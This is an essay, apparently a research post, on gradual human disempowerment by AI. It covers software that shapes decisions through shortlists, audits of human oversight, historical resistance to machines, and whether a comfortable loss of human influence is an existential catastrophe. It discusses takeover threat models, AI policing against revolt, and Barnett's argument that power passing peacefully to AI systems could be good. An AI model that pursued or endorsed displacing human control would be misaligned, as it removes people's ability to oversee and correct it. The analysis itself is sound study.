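If planning software drops the park from the shortlist because the park earns no revenue, groups B and C vote for the data centre over the homes. If it drops the data centre, the homes win, and if it drops the homes, the park wins. The software can produce any of these results with a rule for making the shortlist and no goal.

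Civil servants have long influenced ministers' decisions by drawing up shortlists of options. If AI drew up the shortlists for councils, this influence could be harder to notice if every council used the same software and no official remembered which options it had left out. A resident could still propose an omitted option, such as a park, as long as the council accepted proposals from outside the software.

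Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. But if reviewers used to reject 20% of recommendations and now reject 2%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. An auditor could find out which by inserting deliberately bad recommendations, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays.

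Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their agency. AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The first reason largely disappears if AI has no goals, because whoever controls the software can change its instructions. The other two still apply. If 5% of a country's air traffic controllers retire each year and nobody trains replacements, half will be gone in about 14 years. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise needed to do so.

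### The case that society would fight back

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios include only harmful feedback and underrate how people respond to a perceived threat. People act on what they believe is happening, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may likewise organise against it, even if the real cause was a bad business decision. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development, and thinks this could happen before the AI arrives.

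He also expects people to take sides. Employees and suppliers of AI companies might defend the technology, while people it had displaced or shut out might organise against it. The displaced workers would often be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers displaced by automation did. The conflict might end in reform, revolution or repression.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. If one country's citizens lost their influence, people elsewhere could treat it as a warning. But these differences protect people only if competition does not force the cautious countries to copy the others.

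This is a good criticism of any forecast that people will let disempowerment happen without resisting. It shows that resistance in the feedback model above will be greater than zero, but the model also requires resistance to stay strong as people lose influence. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI policing to prevent a successful revolt, but he does not show that they are wrong. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that societies escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee that they will escape one in which AI could outthink them.

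Karl Polanyi described such resistance in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that nineteenth-century governments had deliberately created markets that treated labour and land like any other goods, and that people then defended themselves against the results through factory laws, trade unions, social insurance and tariffs. Polanyi called this the "double movement". He thought the defence was largely spontaneous, because governments as different as those of Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Prussia adopted similar measures without a common plan or ideology. He also argued that slowing a change can do good even if the change can't be stopped. In his example, the Tudor and early Stuart kings could not stop landlords from enclosing common fields, but they slowed enclosure enough to give the people who lived off those fields time to find other work.

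Polanyi's history suggests that victims do not always need much power, because other people may have reasons to protect them. English landowners supported factory laws partly because they disliked the mill owners. Prussia restricted child labour in 1839, after a general had reported that factory districts could not supply enough fit recruits. The general's reason would disappear if armies no longer needed soldiers, but rivalries like the landowners' might remain. Polanyi did not think social protection guaranteed a good outcome, because he thought the strain between it and markets had helped bring fascism to power.

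Davidson is optimistic for a different reason. A coup or a hostile AI may succeed before anyone can respond, and the people or systems behind it will fight back. If people lose influence slowly, researchers can study the problem as it develops and use better AI to help solve it, without facing a determined opponent. People would also have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

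Waiting is safe only if people act while they still can. Suppose they start with 100 points of influence, lose 2 a year, and need at least 50 to reverse the loss. They then have 25 years. If they take 15 years to agree that something is wrong and another 5 to change the law, they succeed five years early. If agreement takes 22 years, the law would not change until year 27, which is too late, although they understand the problem much better by then. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to postpone detailed solutions, but people have to start measuring their influence early, or nobody will know how much time is left.

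### What the Luddites and the Swing rioters won

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines at night, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička describes them as opponents of the power loom, which was true mainly in Lancashire. Midlands stocking knitters, who had long worked on knitting frames, objected to employers who used wide frames and untrained workers to make cheap, shoddy goods. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did the same work.

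The knitters had some leverage because their frames stood in cottages and small workshops across hundreds of villages, where nobody could guard them all. The knitters broke about a thousand, and by early 1812 many employers had agreed to pay better rates. But the higher rates did not last, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the trade.

The croppers did worse. In April 1812, about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, but the owner defended it with a few workmen and soldiers. One soldier refused to fire, and the army flogged him. The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, made frame-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. According to figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Yorkshire had 3,378 croppers, of whom 1,170 had no work by 1817 and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

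The Swing riots began in August 1830, when farm labourers in Kent destroyed a threshing machine. Hand threshing had been their main winter work. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, and farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 broken threshing machines in *Captain Swing* (1969). The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and Rudé considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Many labourers also won higher wages, at least for a while.

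The labourers succeeded partly because meeting their demand cost farmers little. Farmers paid a local tax that supported labourers without work, so replacing labourers with a machine raised the tax and offset some of the savings in wages. Suppose a threshing machine saved a farmer £20 a year in wages but added £12 to his tax. If keeping it also put a barn and crops worth £200 at risk of arson, he would lose money on average once the yearly risk exceeded 4%. Some magistrates even urged farmers to give up their machines.

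The riots also frightened voters into supporting parliamentary reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The rioters themselves gained little from reform, though. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, but only to better-off men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In 1834 Parliament also made poor relief much harsher.

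Neither movement relied entirely on employers' need for labour, because people without jobs can still break machines. So people might keep some power to disrupt an automated economy. But companies can guard a few data centres more easily than farmers could guard thousands of barns, and a farmer who gave up his threshing machine lost only a few pounds a year. The owners of an automated economy would lose much more by giving in. Both groups' descendants also still had other work after mechanisation, through which they later gained unions and votes.

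### Resistance to AI so far

People have already begun to resist AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to sabotage systems by corrupting their training data, and union campaigns. The clearest successes have come from workers whom employers still need. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and later won a contract that restricts automation.

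Such strikes would achieve less against an employer that could keep operating without the strikers. *Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (2026), which is not about AI, models an institution that partly functions during a strike. The continuing work discourages people from striking, but it also reduces disruption, so the institution makes less effort to resolve the dispute. If the second effect is strong enough, the strike lasts longer. Dockworkers facing a port that ran at 90% of capacity without them might strike for a year and win nothing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that rulers who had seized power could use AI workers to defeat strikes and civil disobedience in the same way.

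Employees of AI companies have unusual leverage, though they do not always use it to urge caution. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a project that used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. At OpenAI in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The employees had overruled a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Their threat worked because OpenAI could not build its systems without them, and it would be weaker if AI did more of the research.

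Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline workers, but the governor vetoed it. These measures would make automated decisions fairer but do little to keep employers dependent on people. Another Illinois law, passed in August 2025, comes closer to doing that by reserving psychotherapy for licensed professionals, although legislators wanted to protect patients rather than human influence.

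In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He presented differing state rules as a handicap in a race with foreign adversaries, which is the competitive pressure that MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The Senate vote shows that politicians can still stop such a measure almost unanimously, but they did so while companies and governments needed most of the electorate.

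## Whether a comfortable loss of influence would be a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. That category would include a future in which people never regain their influence but stay healthy, well fed and entertained for as long as the species lasts. Many people would find it absurd to put that future in the same class as a war that kills everyone.

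### Lost potential

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002): a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm has to be global and what he calls terminal, meaning that it kills its victims or permanently ruins their chance of living as they hope to. His examples of terminal harm to individuals include a life sentence in prison. A prisoner may have a warm cell and good food, so comfort does not stop a harm from being terminal. Bostrom also says that a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where drugs and conditioning keep almost everyone content, might halt humanity's development forever.

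By the same definition, enormous suffering is not existential if humanity can recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar unnecessarily high. If a transition to AI starved a hundred million people and humanity then recovered, it would not count as existential, although it would be among the worst events in history.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia with little or no value. Relative disempowerment could only be the third. Since it need not leave anyone hungry or afraid, the case for calling it a catastrophe depends on how much better the future would otherwise have been.

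One could measure potential by the best future that is still possible, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects this with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as before, yet the takeover still looks like a catastrophe. She prefers to compare expected values, which weight each future by its probability. If $F$ is the value of a future that people direct, $C$ the value of one in which they have no influence, and $p$ the chance that they regain it, then after the loss the future is worth

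$$E = pF + (1-p)C$$

If $F$ is 100, $C$ is 10 and $p$ is 1%, the future is worth 10.9, and people have lost nearly everything they could have hoped for. If $C$ is 90 instead, the future is worth 90.1, and the loss is regrettable but hardly a catastrophe.

People who disagree about comfortable disempowerment are therefore often disagreeing about $C$ and $F$. According to the entry on dystopias on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged people do today, because a world designed to produce happiness could contain vastly more of it. Someone with more modest hopes would be delighted if everyone lived that well forever. $F$ also has to include the wars and blunders of people who run their own affairs, so it may be well below the best they could do.

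### How comfort could turn into hunger

$C$ would be much lower if comfort did not last. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people would probably not survive long after losing control, but in its scenario AI systems control the future and take a growing share of resources. If AI has no goals, something else would have to turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

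One possible cause is that land and energy become more expensive. Suppose a family spends 10% of its income on food. Its income grows by 3% a year, but data centres compete with farms for land and electricity, so food prices rise by 6%. The share of income it spends on food after $t$ years is

$$0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.06}{1.03}\right)^t$$

Food takes half the family's income after 56 years and all of it after about 80, even though the income has grown more than tenfold by then. People without property could starve while landowners grow richer, without any AI system wanting the land. A government could prevent this by raising everyone's payments in line with food prices, if people could still make it do so.

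Producers might also neglect what people need. If human customers account for a tiny part of the economy, the makers of fertiliser and tractor parts may earn more by serving other customers. Small markets can survive, as the one for harpsichords has, but they are poorly served when a product is expensive to develop. American companies developed few drugs for rare diseases until 1983, when Congress offered tax credits and exclusive selling rights. Ordinary medicines could be neglected in the same way if laboratories and chemical plants earned far more by supplying machines. This too could happen even if AI has no goals, though shortages would give people some warning.

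Machines do not need breathable air or a mild climate, so their use could damage the environment for everyone. Because this would harm the owners too, it would continue only if they could not agree to stop it or no longer knew how.

The scenario requires AI to have goals only at the step where AI systems decide that people are wasting good land and take it from them. Without that step, hunger would threaten everybody only if a shared system failed and nobody could repair it.

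### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that people should not treat every loss of human power as a disaster.

1. A group's share of power can shrink while its members live better, because a growing economy has more for everyone.
2. The welfare and freedom of those who gain power matter as much as those of the group that loses it.
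3. Advanced AI systems will probably have complex preferences of their own, and perhaps conscious experiences, so they would matter too.
4. If people lost most of their relative power to such systems without violence or theft, the result could be good overall.

Barnett's main example is the English aristocracy, which Duvenaud and Millidge use as a warning. Many aristocrats stayed rich as industry grew, and millions of other people became better off. Parents likewise accept that their children will grow up and pursue their own aims. Barnett says most people would be horrified if someone engineered children to exist only to serve their parents. He sees little moral difference between that and building an AI with preferences and forcing it to serve us.

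He calls a decline peaceful if people keep their legal rights and do not become poor. He thinks they could live off their property, as pensioners do. He points out that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, but that the law usually protects us from it.

Readers of his posts were not convinced. One asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitats. Another doubted that AI systems would become rich. Industrial workers gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, this reader argued, but an employer could copy an AI worker until its wage barely covered the cost of running it.

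### If the successors have no interests

The agentless version assumes that Barnett's third premise is false. He bases moral worth on the capacity to have meaningful preferences, and software with no goals has no such preferences. Someone who thinks feelings matter more than preferences could reply that such software might still feel pleasure. But it would not want power, so gaining power would not satisfy any wish it had.

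This removes Barnett's main reason for welcoming disempowerment. When the aristocracy declined, a small group lost influence and a much larger one gained it. If AI has no goals, the influence that most people lose goes either to a few other people, the reverse of what happened when the aristocracy declined, or to nobody.

Other philosophers also think that successors to humanity could matter. In Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that he focuses on humanity because people are the only beings we know of who respond to moral argument, and he would include any new moral agents they created. Greaves likewise thinks that replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe if the replacements are intelligent and sentient. She adds that even AI without feelings could produce a good future by creating large numbers of happy beings. Software with no goals, however,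 would do this only if somebody had told it to. Otherwise, most of an automated economy could resemble what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society", full of intricate activity that benefits no one, with people living comfortably in a small part of it.

Barnett's reasons for not being afraid hold up better. His first premise does not depend on what AI is like. His confidence in the law is in one way more reasonable if AI has no goals, because people took the dolphins' habitat out of a desire for it that such software would lack. People would still need protection from other people and from neglect. But the law protects a weak individual partly because everyone else wants the same protection and can help enforce it. If nobody outside a small group could enforce anything, Barnett's comparison with ordinary citizens would no longer hold.

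### A rich minority rules everyone else

Permanent comfort could take several forms. Ord classifies dystopias by whether some, most or none of the people in them want them to continue. In one that suits a few, a thousand families might own all the machines, including those that police the streets, and pay everyone else generously. The families could stop paying at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old account of what is wrong with this. He understands freedom as non-domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "independence from arbitrary power". A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit gives the example of the American colonists in the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed them, but declared that it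 had the right to impose such taxes again, so it remained their master even while treating them kindly.

On this account, the arrangement is an injustice because the families wrong everyone else from the first day, even if the payments never stop. It is also an existential catastrophe if the families waste most of what humanity could achieve. Bostrom's examples of existential catastrophe include a permanent world government with narrow or mistaken values. But the families are still people, and others can appeal to their consciences. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited great power from the dictator Franco in 1975 and helped turn the country into a democracy. His example gives only a little hope, though, because he ruled a country that still needed its people.

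### Well-kept wards

Now imagine that software looks after everyone according to a charter that people wrote centuries ago, and that most people like this arrangement. The software gives them homes, medicine and anything else they ask for, except a way to change the charter.

No living person dominates these wards, though the people who wrote the charter arguably do. Thomas Jefferson objected to that kind of rule in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A permanent charter would also make its writers' mistakes permanent. If it has 20 important provisions and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 36%. Well-meaning Europeans who wrote such a charter in 1700 would probably have allowed slavery and kept women out of public life.

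People in this world have lost what Ord calls the "capacity to push towards what is best or what is just". That loss is a catastrophe if the charter contains a grave error, even if they are too content to notice it. The case for calling it a catastrophe is much weaker if the charter happens to be excellent.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what sort of people would develop under a perfectly good despot. He expected them to become passive, because they would have little reason to think about public affairs if their thoughts changed nothing. This is a good argument that self-government has value apart from the laws it produces. But many people today take almost no part in public life and still have good friendships and interesting work, so it would be hard to show that losing self-government alone is nearly as bad as extinction.

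### Prosperity that nobody directs

In the last case, everyone owns shares, has secure rights and lives well. Competition between automated companies determines what they build, which research they do and how they use land. No government or group of owners can change the general direction, which nobody wants.

Pettit's account provides little basis for objecting to this, because he holds that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised group, can dominate, and a system cannot. Other philosophers speak of structural domination, which McBride discusses in *Freedom as non-domination*. A worker who can leave any employer but cannot live without one may be trapped, even though no particular employer has trapped her. The idea fits people who can sell their shares in any company but cannot escape what all the companies do together. Still, it is hard to say who has treated them unjustly if they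 all have equal rights and equal wealth.

This economy could still destroy more of humanity's potential than the thousand families would, because it has nobody in charge who could be persuaded to change course. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory and their way of life spread without anyone choosing it for humanity.

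Assadi does not assume that such a future is bad, and farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible. People have sometimes stopped particular developments they disliked, as when governments banned the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. They could no longer do this in the undirected economy, so a critic who argues that humanity cannot lose the ability to direct its history, because it never had it, is only partly right.

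Putting somebody in charge would not be a safe remedy either. Assadi suggests that a world government could restrain competition, but warns that trying this might create other serious risks. A government able to restrain every company might also have enough power to rule like the thousand families.

### What would settle the disagreement

Anyone who claims that comfortable disempowerment is an existential catastrophe has to show that both $C$ and $p$ in the earlier formula are small. Describing a life that sounds dull or humiliating is not enough. If people have an even chance of regaining their influence, the future is worth at least half of $F$ even if $C$ is zero. A defender of the claim also has to explain what people would have done with their influence, and why that would probably have been much better than what they got. The most convincing answer is that people would have kept finding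 and correcting moral mistakes, because this does not require anyone to know in advance what the mistakes are.

A critic has to show that people would remain well off after the change is complete, through higher land prices, failed harvests and new diseases, under arrangements they could not alter. The critic also has to show that those arrangements are about as good as anything people would have chosen later, after more thought, which is hard to show for any society so far.
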